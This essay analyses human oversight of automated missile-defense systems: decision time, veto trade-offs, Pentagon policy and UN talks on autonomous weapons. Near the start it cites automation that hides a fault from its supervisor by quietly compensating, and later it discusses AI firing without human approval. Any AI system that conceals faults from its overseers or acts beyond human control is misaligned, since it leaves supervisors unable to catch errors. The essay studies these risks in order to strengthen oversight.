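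Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, describe how automation can hide a fault from its supervisor. In their example, seaweed fouls the propeller of an uncrewed boat, and the automation increases engine power to keep the boat on schedule. The supervisor sees nothing wrong until the system reaches its limit and fails. They propose that automation should alert supervisors when it is compensating for a fault, and that designers should train supervisors to read these warnings.

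Such a warning could have helped the USS Gettysburg, whose new watch did not know that the ship's IFF was unreliable. The crew could have given less weight to a missing reply. The warning would also have given them a good reason to use more of the available time, although it would not have saved any.

The equipment also has to detect its own faults. The Tornado's cockpit instruments did not show that its identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder had failed, and the Patriot crew could not tell an aircraft with a broken transponder from an enemy missile.

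### Keeping the operator involved

Adaptive automation takes over tasks when a person has too much to do and returns them when the load falls. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested ways of making these handovers with 24 US Army aviators, who did four cockpit-like tasks at once. In some sessions, the computer suggested a handover and the aviator decided whether to accept it, while in others the computer took or returned the task without the aviator's approval.

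At random moments, the researchers froze the screen and asked the pilots what was going on. Pilots who had chosen their handovers scored 0.82 to 0.85 out of 1 on questions about comprehension, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 when handovers were forced. Part of this gap may come from the questions. One was about which tasks the computer had been doing, and that is easier to remember for someone who made the choice.

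The researchers also added a panel that showed how the automation decided when to step in. They conclude that this panel raised workload and made it harder for pilots to anticipate events, but in their table of averages, pilots anticipated events better with the panel and rated their own workload almost the same. The result on voluntary handovers is more dependable.

Nobody measured how many seconds a voluntary handover saves during an emergency, and asking for consent takes time too. Cowen and Williams recommend requiring the operator's consent because it keeps people engaged, but they make an exception when almost no time remains. Voluntary handover is therefore most useful before an attack, when a crew can practice identifying ordinary traffic by hand while the computer handles the rest.

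The evidence on training has a similar gap. *Cognitive reinforcement for aircrew coordination with autonomous collaborative platforms in next-generation fighters* reports that cognitive training reduced both errors and response times in a simulated fighter task. The redesigned Patriot course also had good results, but no published times. If training could cut the median recovery time from 8 seconds to 4, the chance of understanding within 5 seconds would rise from 17% to 67% under the earlier formula. It is unknown whether realistic practice with machine errors can halve a missile crew's recovery time.

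How often labels are wrong in such practice matters, as well as how much practice a crew gets. A crew that never sees a wrong label learns to approve everything, but one that sees wrong labels in half its engagements may learn to hold fire against real missiles. Cowen and Williams add that training cannot make up for a display that hides what the automation is doing.

### Detecting the threat sooner

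A distant sensor can add far more to the time available than a taller mast can. In the earlier sea-skimming missile example, suppose an aircraft detects the missile 20 km before it crosses the ship's radar horizon, and the ship needs 5 seconds to receive the track and match it to its own picture.

| Illustration | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original time budget | 60 s | 10 s |
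| Earlier detection | +67 s | +22 s |
| Receiving and matching the track | −5 s | −5 s |
| New time budget | about 122 s | about 27 s |

If the median recovery time is 8 seconds, the extra time against the fast missile would raise the chance of understanding it from about 67% to 99%. The crew can gain even more time against a missile fired from far away. By the figures Jones and colleagues used for the hypersonic DF-17, a sensor that tracked the missile from launch could give the crew up to ten more minutes to prepare than the ship's own radar would. They would still have to wait until an interceptor could reach the missile.

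These gains depend on the shared track being right. If a network delivers a wrong label two minutes early, the crew has that much longer to get used to it. In the F/A-18 case, the two Patriot batteries made each other more confident in the same mistake.

An outer layer of defense gives the crew more time for each threat by reducing the number that reach the inner layer. If 12 missiles approach a ship and the crew has 60 seconds to decide, it has 5 seconds for each. If an outer layer destroys six, the crew has 10 seconds for each. However, the outer layer also adds interceptors and debris to the display, and someone has to check which missiles it missed.

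The most ambitious plan of this kind is Golden Dome. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Details Begin to Emerge* lists missile-warning satellites, data-relay satellites and space-based interceptors among the system's expected parts. Nobody has published how many seconds the network would give an operator. The magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has described its architecture to companies only in classified briefings.

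### Who gets the seconds that AI saves?

In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for AI software to identify space and missile threats. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the software should combine radar, satellite imagery, video and intelligence reports, and attach a confidence score to each alert. It should display a result within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two.

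A five-second limit is short compared with the two minutes of warning at Al Udeid, but some Iron Dome officers have only five seconds for the whole decision. The limit also covers just the time until the result appears on the screen, so it doesn't include the time a person needs to understand it.

Faster identification creates spare time, and the designers and commanders decide how to use it. Suppose a defense has 30 seconds between detecting a missile and its last chance to launch, and identification takes 12 of them. A person then has 18 seconds to decide. If AI identifies the missile in 2 seconds, there are three obvious ways to use the 10 seconds it saves:

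- **Give them to the operator**, who now has 28 seconds to decide.
- **Fire sooner**, for example as soon as the identification is complete. This leaves more time for a second shot but removes the operator's step.
- **Buy less hardware.** An interceptor that leaves earlier can cover more distance, so the defense needs fewer of them.

The third option will be tempting for Golden Dome's planners because it could reduce the program's cost. The American Physical Society's estimates imply that each second of human decision time in the space layer could cost about $1 billion or more in additional interceptors. At that rate, cutting the 10 seconds in this example from decision time would save at least $10 billion.

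Peck quotes the Pentagon's request for alerts that support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows." The same software could therefore help an officer examine a doubtful track or send the track straight to a weapon.

Some planners want to use AI to reduce the number of people. Defense One (2025) quotes an industry representative, Wald, who would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for fire control and cut the number needed from a dozen to "two men in a can." Two people can supervise a faster machine, but they can't also cross-check each other's reports as a larger crew can. Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) reports that the Army planned a less drastic first step, which was to define what operators do at each terminal, and then which data they need, before adding more automation. That exercise could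 show which tasks humans should keep, or it could just produce a list of tasks to automate.

### Deciding before the threat appears

When there is too little time to decide about each missile, a commander can decide about a whole class of missiles hours earlier. Air defenders already do this by marking corridors for friendly aircraft and zones in which a battery may engage, and by setting a weapons control status. Under "weapons hold," crews fire only in self-defense or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight," they fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free," they may fire at any target they have not identified as friendly.

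On Aegis ships, the crew can program such decisions into the computer as doctrine statements. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes several types. One sends IFF queries automatically within a chosen area, another assigns identities from a track's location, speed, course and IFF reply, and a third removes tracks that look like clutter. Separate statements control whether the system recommends a shot or fires by itself.

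In the next example, a commander sets a rule in advance for tracks that have not yet appeared. The system may fire at any inbound track that is outside the friendly corridor, does not answer IFF and exceeds a set speed. The table compares two values for that speed.

| Track (illustration) | Speed | In corridor? | IFF reply? | Limit of 600 m/s | Limit of 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 1,300 m/s | No | No | Fires | Fires |
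| Cruise missile | 300 m/s | No | No | Holds | Fires |
| Returning jet on its planned route | 260 m/s | Yes | No | Holds | Holds |
| Returning jet sent another way | 260 m/s | No | No | Holds | Fires |

The higher limit protects both jets but leaves the cruise missile to the crew. The lower limit stops the cruise missile but also destroys a friendly jet whose IFF has failed and whose route has changed. Either way, nobody needs decision time once the track appears, because the commander already decided by choosing the limit. A cautious commander could automate only the fast tracks and have people approve the rest, which would leave them free to focus on the cases where a mistake is most likely.

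A rule of this kind is reliable only while its assumptions hold. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets, the IFF was unreliable, and the watch changed. Any of these could have made a rule written that afternoon unsafe. A commander can reduce the danger by giving each rule an end time and naming the events that suspend it, such as an IFF fault or a change to the flight plan. Someone then has to watch for those events, but usually has minutes or hours to do so instead of seconds.

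An attacker can exploit a rule too. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, recall the January 2024 attack on Tower 22, an American base in Jordan. An enemy drone arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. The enemy drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. A rule against firing on any drone on a return route would be vulnerable to an attack like this.

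The same article describes a case where a missing rule mattered much more than time. Drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them but could not establish their intent, and nobody had the authority to act, so reacting faster would not have helped.

Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's civil defense warnings as a model. A radar detection can set off an alarm within seconds without a human decision, because officials wrote the rules in advance and tested them against thousands of real launches. The comparison supports rehearsing rules, but it is limited because a false engagement can kill an aircrew, whereas a false siren sends people to a shelter unnecessarily.

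### The Army's default and the Navy's

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis because the two systems can automate much the same steps, but the Army and the Navy have used them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that crews have very little time to decide about ballistic missiles. The Navy preferred to have people decide. Several sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do it manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode.

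A Navy training manual from 1991 also warned sailors that IFF might malfunction. It told them to have as many aircraft as possible look at any contact that did not reply. But if time was short, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." This rule, set in advance, makes a shortage of time a reason to shoot. It may suit a ship under missile attack, but it is dangerous when the ship's own jets are returning.

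Patriot crews who trusted the computer shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, while the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988 after overlooking correct data from the ship's Aegis system. Kahn and colleagues overstate what Aegis could do when they write that it had identified the aircraft as civilian. The system could not tell one type of aircraft from another.

The comparison can't show which approach is safer, because it covers very few accidents and the two services defend against different mixes of missiles and aircraft. It was published in November 2024, a month before the Navy's Gettysburg shootdown, so it leaves out that case. The Navy's approach needs more people than a Patriot station has.

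### Who changes Golden Dome's settings?

Guetlein described a plan for Golden Dome that would use both approaches at different times. At a conference on September 14, 2026, he said that its command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more ..." Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, had already gone further. She argues in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) that the system's timelines require it to make decisions without human input.

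Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and accept that no person could decide on each of thousands of tracks during a hypersonic attack. But they object that Guetlein "describes a slider without deciding who moves it." Someone must decide whether the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then carry out alone, and what it should do with a track that could be a launch or debris. An adversary may also learn which signals lead to more automation.

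A person who moves the slider during an attack needs time to understand the situation, just as an operator does. Suppose the United States bought only enough space-based interceptors for a shield with no decision time, and an officer then took 30 seconds to authorize automatic firing. By the American Physical Society's estimates, the shield would have fewer than half the interceptors it needed against ten solid-fueled North Korean missiles.

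If the computer moves the slider, the delay disappears, but one error can do more damage. If a sensor fault created 20 false launches, the computer would classify them as a sudden attack, switch itself to automatic firing and then target the same false tracks. Requiring a second kind of sensor to confirm the attack would reduce this risk but use up some of the time saved.

Commanders could instead raise the level of automation days ahead, when intelligence suggests that an attack is likely. They would have time to consult each other and warn friendly forces, but the system would still be in its peacetime setting if an attack came as a surprise. During a long crisis, they might also leave the system on automatic while ordinary test launches and satellite launches continue.

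The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* proposes that, before an emergency begins, the government name an authority who can order, override and answer for automated decisions. It also proposes requiring systems to record what they observed, which options they evaluated and which software version made the choice. These records would help investigators find out whether a bad result came from the data, the software or the rule, but they would not give anyone more time during an attack.

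The Space Force has agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies to build prototype interceptors by 2028. Gopalaswamy and Dant reviewed the government's awards in October 2026 and found contracts for interceptors, satellites and launches, but none for the rules that would connect a sensor to a weapon or for testing those rules.

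## When does the human role become nominal?

A human role is nominal when it exists in the procedures but does not change which targets a system engages. The clearest example is an operator who has a veto but no time to use it. An operator who does cancel shots also contributes nothing if they are as likely to cancel a correct shot as a mistaken one. The defense then fires less often but is no better at telling a missile from an airliner.

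### A test for a veto

Let q be the share of the machine's intended engagements that are wrong, such as a shot at a friendly jet. Let h be the chance that the person cancels a wrong engagement, and f the chance that the person cancels a right one. A veto reduces the expected loss only if:

q · h · (cost of a wrong shot) > (1 − q) · f · (cost of a missed threat)

The left side is the loss the person prevents, and the right side is the loss the person causes. If, for illustration, q is 0.01, h is 0.5 and f is 0.02, the left side is 0.005 times the loss from a wrong shot, and the right side is 0.0198 times the loss from a missed threat. With these values, the veto is worth having only if the loss from a wrong shot is at least about four times the loss from a missed threat.

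Over 1,000 intended engagements, this operator would stop five of the ten wrong shots and cancel about 20 correct ones. Four out of five cancellations would be mistakes. The veto could still be worthwhile because shooting down an airliner may well be more than four times as bad as missing one rocket, especially if another layer of defense can still stop the rocket.

Rearranging the formula shows what happens as the operator gets worse at telling right from wrong:

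cost of a wrong shot / cost of a missed threat > (1 − q)/q × f/h

With q at 0.01, the right side is 99 × f/h. If h equals f, a wrong shot has to be 99 times as bad as a missed threat. But if it is that bad, the commander would do better to switch the system off, and if it is less bad, to let every shot go. The person's choices are unrelated to whether the machine is right, so they never beat both of these fixed rules. An engagement this person cancels is still only 1% likely to have been wrong, compared with 20% for the operator in the first example.

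In the extreme case, the operator freezes, and h and f are both 0 under veto and both 1 under approval. The setting then decides the outcome, so whoever chose it has more influence than the person at the console.

The test covers only shots that the machine is set to take. It excludes threats that the machine doesn't engage, and cases like the USS Vincennes, where people made the identification themselves.

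### How a shortage of time brings h and f together

Suppose an operator who understands the situation cancels 80% of wrong shots and 1% of right ones. An operator who doesn't understand it cancels 2% of both, out of general unease. The table combines these assumed figures with the chances, calculated earlier, that the operator understands in time, again with q at 0.01.

| Illustration | Chance of understanding in time | h | f | A wrong shot must cost |
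|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 s to decide, median recovery time 8 s | 79% | 64% | 1.2% | about 2 missed threats |
| 5 s to decide, median recovery time 8 s | 17% | 15% | 1.8% | about 12 missed threats |
| 5 s to decide, median recovery time 20 s | 0.3% | 2.2% | 2.0% | about 90 missed threats |

The gap between h and f shrinks in proportion to the operator's chance of understanding in time. In the last row the gap is almost zero, but the operator still cancels about one shot in 50 and so would look active in the ship's records.

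Much of the harm comes from cancelling out of unease. If the operator with 5 seconds and a median of 8 never cancelled without a specific reason, h would be about 14% and f about 0.2%. A wrong shot would have to be only 1.2 times as bad as a missed threat for the veto to be worthwhile. The operator would rarely cancel a shot, but the cancellations would usually help.

No military has published h or f for a missile defense crew. An exercise could measure them by giving some tracks false labels without telling the crew, but it would have to be large. With only ten false labels, a crew that catches 15% of wrong engagements would miss all ten in about one exercise in five, and the examiners might wrongly conclude that its role was nominal.

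### Has practice emptied human control of meaning?

Bode and Watts argue that the human role in air defense is already nominal in some situations. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defense systems and examined several failures: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Iran in 2020.

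They call human control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate because the systems are too fast, too complex and too demanding. Control has also come to mean less over time, as militaries handed task after task to machines and left people with roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex."

Governments have built and used such systems for decades, and Bode and Watts think this has created an unspoken norm that a small human role is acceptable, even though no government announced that a few seconds of passive supervision is enough. They fear that this norm will undercut any stricter standard that diplomats write down. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, extends the argument to loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, and to AI software that helps commanders choose targets.

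The catalogue is good evidence that automation is widespread, but it describes equipment, so it isn't evidence of how often crews catch errors. One of Bode's examples is Crotale, a French short-range system that gives its operator a limited time to override the software. In the description Bode quotes, the operator can override the software's choice of sensor, which is different from vetoing the shot. The failures are also a biased sample because they include only accidents.

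Time pressure also explains these failures less well than the demands of the task and the lack of information, which Bode and Watts stress too. Bode writes that operators often have "only a couple of seconds" to decide, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the captain of the Vincennes had nearly four minutes.

A critic could add that practice has sometimes moved toward more human control. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force made Patriot crews get approval for each engagement. An Aegis captain may sail for months with no automatic doctrine active. If practice creates norms, these practices should count too. Bode and Watts accept that militaries have made tactical changes, but see no deeper reconsideration of whether adding more automation is appropriate. The plans for Golden Dome support their view, since the system would become more automated as a threat grows.

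Bode and Watts want international law to require three conditions for human control. Operators must understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses. They must understand the situation and be able to scrutinize the machine's decision instead of over-trusting it. They should also be able to abort. These conditions reasonably describe what raises h without raising f.

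Read strictly, though, these conditions would rule out some defenses that have no good substitute. Nobody can scrutinize a Phalanx engagement against a supersonic missile one mile away. A ship's captain would have to leave the gun off or meet the conditions earlier, by checking what is around the ship before switching the gun to automatic.

### Control before the engagement

Many officers and lawyers think control belongs at this earlier stage. In their view, people control a missile defense by designing it, choosing where and when to use it, and writing its rules of engagement. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, gives Aegis as an example, because its doctrines carry out the commander's intent without the commander making every decision.

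Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, also offers a moral argument. Davidovic is not persuaded that there is a significant moral difference between picking one target and defining a class of targets in advance, if the operator uses information of the same type and quality. On this view, the choice between the two methods should depend on which works better, regardless of how far the operator is from the final decision.

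In the test, good design mainly lowers q, the share of wrong engagements. If it cut q from 1% to 0.1%, the operator in the first example would be worth having only if a wrong shot were about 40 times as bad as a missed threat. A more accurate machine therefore weakens the case for a veto over each shot, even if the operator is as good as before.

An operator watching a track may have information that was unavailable when the rule was written, such as that commanders have just rerouted the returning jets. The design can also cause the error, as when Patriot's broad missile criteria matched a Tornado jet.

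Design can also weaken human control at the console. Davidovic points out that developers test these weapons together with trained operators, and that when operators reject correct recommendations, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept them. In Davidovic's example, testing staff distrust a correct identification whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading information, and the results improve.

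A change like this lowers f, as the developers intended, but it could also lower h, because the same information might have led an operator to reject a wrong identification. The developers would probably not notice the drop in h, because a test in which nearly every recommendation is right provides little evidence about it.

### When a person makes the defense worse

Davidovic mainly argues that a person in the loop sometimes makes a weapon work less well, and that whether it does is an empirical question. One example is ship self-defense systems in autonomous mode, which have to respond faster than a person can. If such a system is safer without a person, it is hard to justify keeping one there on safety grounds.

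An operator with 5 seconds to decide and a median recovery time of 8 seconds would stop about 1.5 of the ten wrong shots in 1,000 engagements, but would also cancel 18 correct ones. If a wrong shot is five times as bad as a missed threat, the operator would prevent harm equal to about 8 missed threats and cause harm equal to 18. Requiring approval for each shot could be worse still in a large salvo, because each threat has to wait for a decision.

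However, q is an average, and a machine's errors often come in runs. Suppose a sensor fault makes half of intended engagements wrong for ten minutes. The same operator's veto would then be worthwhile even if a wrong shot were only an eighth as bad as a missed threat. The operator could help even more by noticing the pattern and taking the whole system out of automatic. Nobody can do that reliably in 5 seconds, but a person might manage it after the second or third suspicious shot. A comparison based on average performance leaves out this benefit, and scripted tests may never produce the fault.

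Someone has to recognize the first error to stop a run of them, and even that may not be enough. Commanders added a check after the Tornado shootdown, but Patriot destroyed the F/A-18 ten days later.

Davidovic agrees with Bode and Watts that much human oversight is an illusion. Bode and Watts would respond by making real control a legal duty, but Davidovic worries that insisting on human control will produce "pretend human control" and draw attention away from other solutions, including not using some weapons at all. For missile defense, which approach is better depends largely on h and f. If a trained crew can tell wrong shots from right ones, the law should protect the time and training the crew needs. If it can't, a legal duty to keep a person at the console would mostly add delay.

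### What the Pentagon requires

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but neither version requires a person to approve each shot. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, so setting up an Aegis doctrine carefully may meet the requirement.

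The 2023 version of the directive normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before it enters service. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks," as long as they target equipment and not people. Phalanx and C-RAM fit this description, and so do the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot when they protect a ship or base. The 2012 version had a similar exemption, and the 2023 version added one for supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

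The exemption thus covers the situations in which supervisors have the least time. In those situations, an unaided crew is also least likely to stop the attack, which is a practical reason for the exemption. Exempt systems still have to meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic testing, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

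The directive defines a supervised system as one whose operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs. Operators don't have to be able to prevent the first wrong shot, so a system might meet the definition if its operator could not save the first aircraft but could save the next three. The directive sets no minimum time for intervening and no minimum chance of catching an error.

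Golden Dome's space-based interceptors would probably fall outside the exemption, because defending a whole country from orbit is hard to describe as local defense of a base or ship. If they could fire without approval, senior officials would have to review them first, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review when the military need is urgent.

### What diplomats agreed about intervening

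Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On September 4, 2026, its expert group adopted a report listing elements for a possible agreement. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system."

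In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the word "capable" makes this definition very broad. It could cover a Patriot battery whose crew approves every shot, because the battery can also fire on its own. Sari also notes that the weapon's parts need only operate "together," so the definition may include separate sensors on a network, and the parts that make up the weapon can change from one engagement to the next. Warships that share tracks over a data link would raise this problem.

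It is less clear whether a defense built to destroy missiles engages its targets in a way that results in loss of life. The Patriot shootdowns show that it can. A draft from December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), left open the possible exclusion of certain types of systems, so governments could still exempt missile defenses explicitly. (GGE stands for Group of Governmental Experts, and LAWS for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

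Under that draft, states were also to ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms. The draft did not define "timely." A person would have to act within the time budget to save an aircraft, but a shutdown a minute later could also count as timely if the attack was still going on. Because of the "and/or," an interceptor that destroys itself after missing could satisfy the clause even if nobody could call it back.

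The final report is weaker than the drafts. The South Korean news magazine 한겨레21 compared it with the June 2026 draft in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) and found that the group had removed many of the safeguards. One would have limited how many engagements a system could carry out by itself. Another would have stopped a system from substantially changing its targets or mission limits without a person's action or approval. The clause on timely deactivation may have survived in some form, since the magazine does not list it among the deletions.

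A limit on the number of engagements might have required a missile defense system to pause after four shots, for example, giving the crew a chance to notice a run of errors before the fifth. In a real saturation attack, the same pause could let a missile through, which may be why a single number for all weapons was unlikely to suit everyone.

Delegations also argued over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement." The second version leaves room for control by a machine. The United States and others got the phrase "human control" removed, according to 한겨레21.

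Pakistan had earlier proposed distinguishing judgement from control. In its proposal, judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control means being able to act on that judgement by starting an attack, stopping one under way or changing its target. The distinction corresponds closely to the difference between recovery time and takeover time, since a crew that has time to press the button but not to understand the situation first has control but cannot exercise judgement.

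The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked for stricter rules, but missile defense is not its main concern. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC reasons that such an object is much less likely to turn out to be civilian when the weapon strikes than, say, a bus that soldiers used earlier in the day.

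Phalanx and Iron Dome could probably operate under these rules. But the rules limit what a system may aim at, and the shootdowns involved mistaken identity. The crew of the Vincennes believed it was firing at a fighter, which is military by nature. The ICRC's other demands are more relevant to such errors. It called for the agreement to keep detailed measures on human judgement and control, realistic testing, and a requirement that the weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Those last four words do not appear in the final report, according to 한겨레21.

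Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called even the weaker text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. But at the convention's review conference, which ended on November 21, the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding one.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will instead draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Only after that will governments decide whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Until governments agree on one, the ability to intervene depends on the existing laws of war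 and national policies such as Directive 3000.09.

### Who answers for an error the supervisor could not prevent?

The December 2025 draft says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and stays with states, the parties to a conflict and individuals throughout the life of the weapon. It doesn't say which individual answers for a particular error, but it does say that states should give operators understandable displays, clear instructions, and training in what the system can and cannot do. A state that has not provided these has weak grounds for blaming the operator.

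A fair judgment of the operator has to start with what that person could have done. In September 2026, a UK parliamentary committee discussing automated decisions in civilian life wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that the reviewer must have permission and practical power to act on an independent judgement in the time available. That condition applies equally well to a missile crew.

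A supervisor who lacks that power can still be blamed because they were the last person to touch the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case came close to becoming one, but avoided the reprimand that the Army's board had recommended.

Other people might have prevented the Tornado shootdown long before the crew saw the track, including those who set the missile criteria and those who sent the battery into the field without its communications equipment. Responsibility spread this widely is hard to enforce because criminal law usually requires intent, knowledge or serious carelessness. None of these people decided to shoot at an aircraft, and possibly none of them did anything a court would punish.

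A commander who switches a defense to automatic, by contrast, can know that some shots are likely to be wrong, even without knowing which. If 1% of engagements are wrong, 1,000 engagements will include about ten wrong ones. The commander can reasonably answer for judging that risk acceptable given the threat, and for how long the system stayed in automatic after the threat passed. This works only if the developers and testers gave the commander an honest estimate of q, and they should answer for that estimate.

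Some deaths would still be no individual's fault, because a commander may take a reasonable risk and be unlucky. A state can still answer for them by compensating the families. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Such a payment does not require proof that any member of the ship's crew committed a crime, but it does not by itself correct the equipment or the training.

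Blame also affects how the next crew behaves. If a military punishes people only for wrong shots, operators will cancel more shots, both wrong and correct, so h and f will both rise. If it punishes them only for missed threats, both will fall. Neither policy makes operators better at telling a friendly jet from a missile in 5 seconds.
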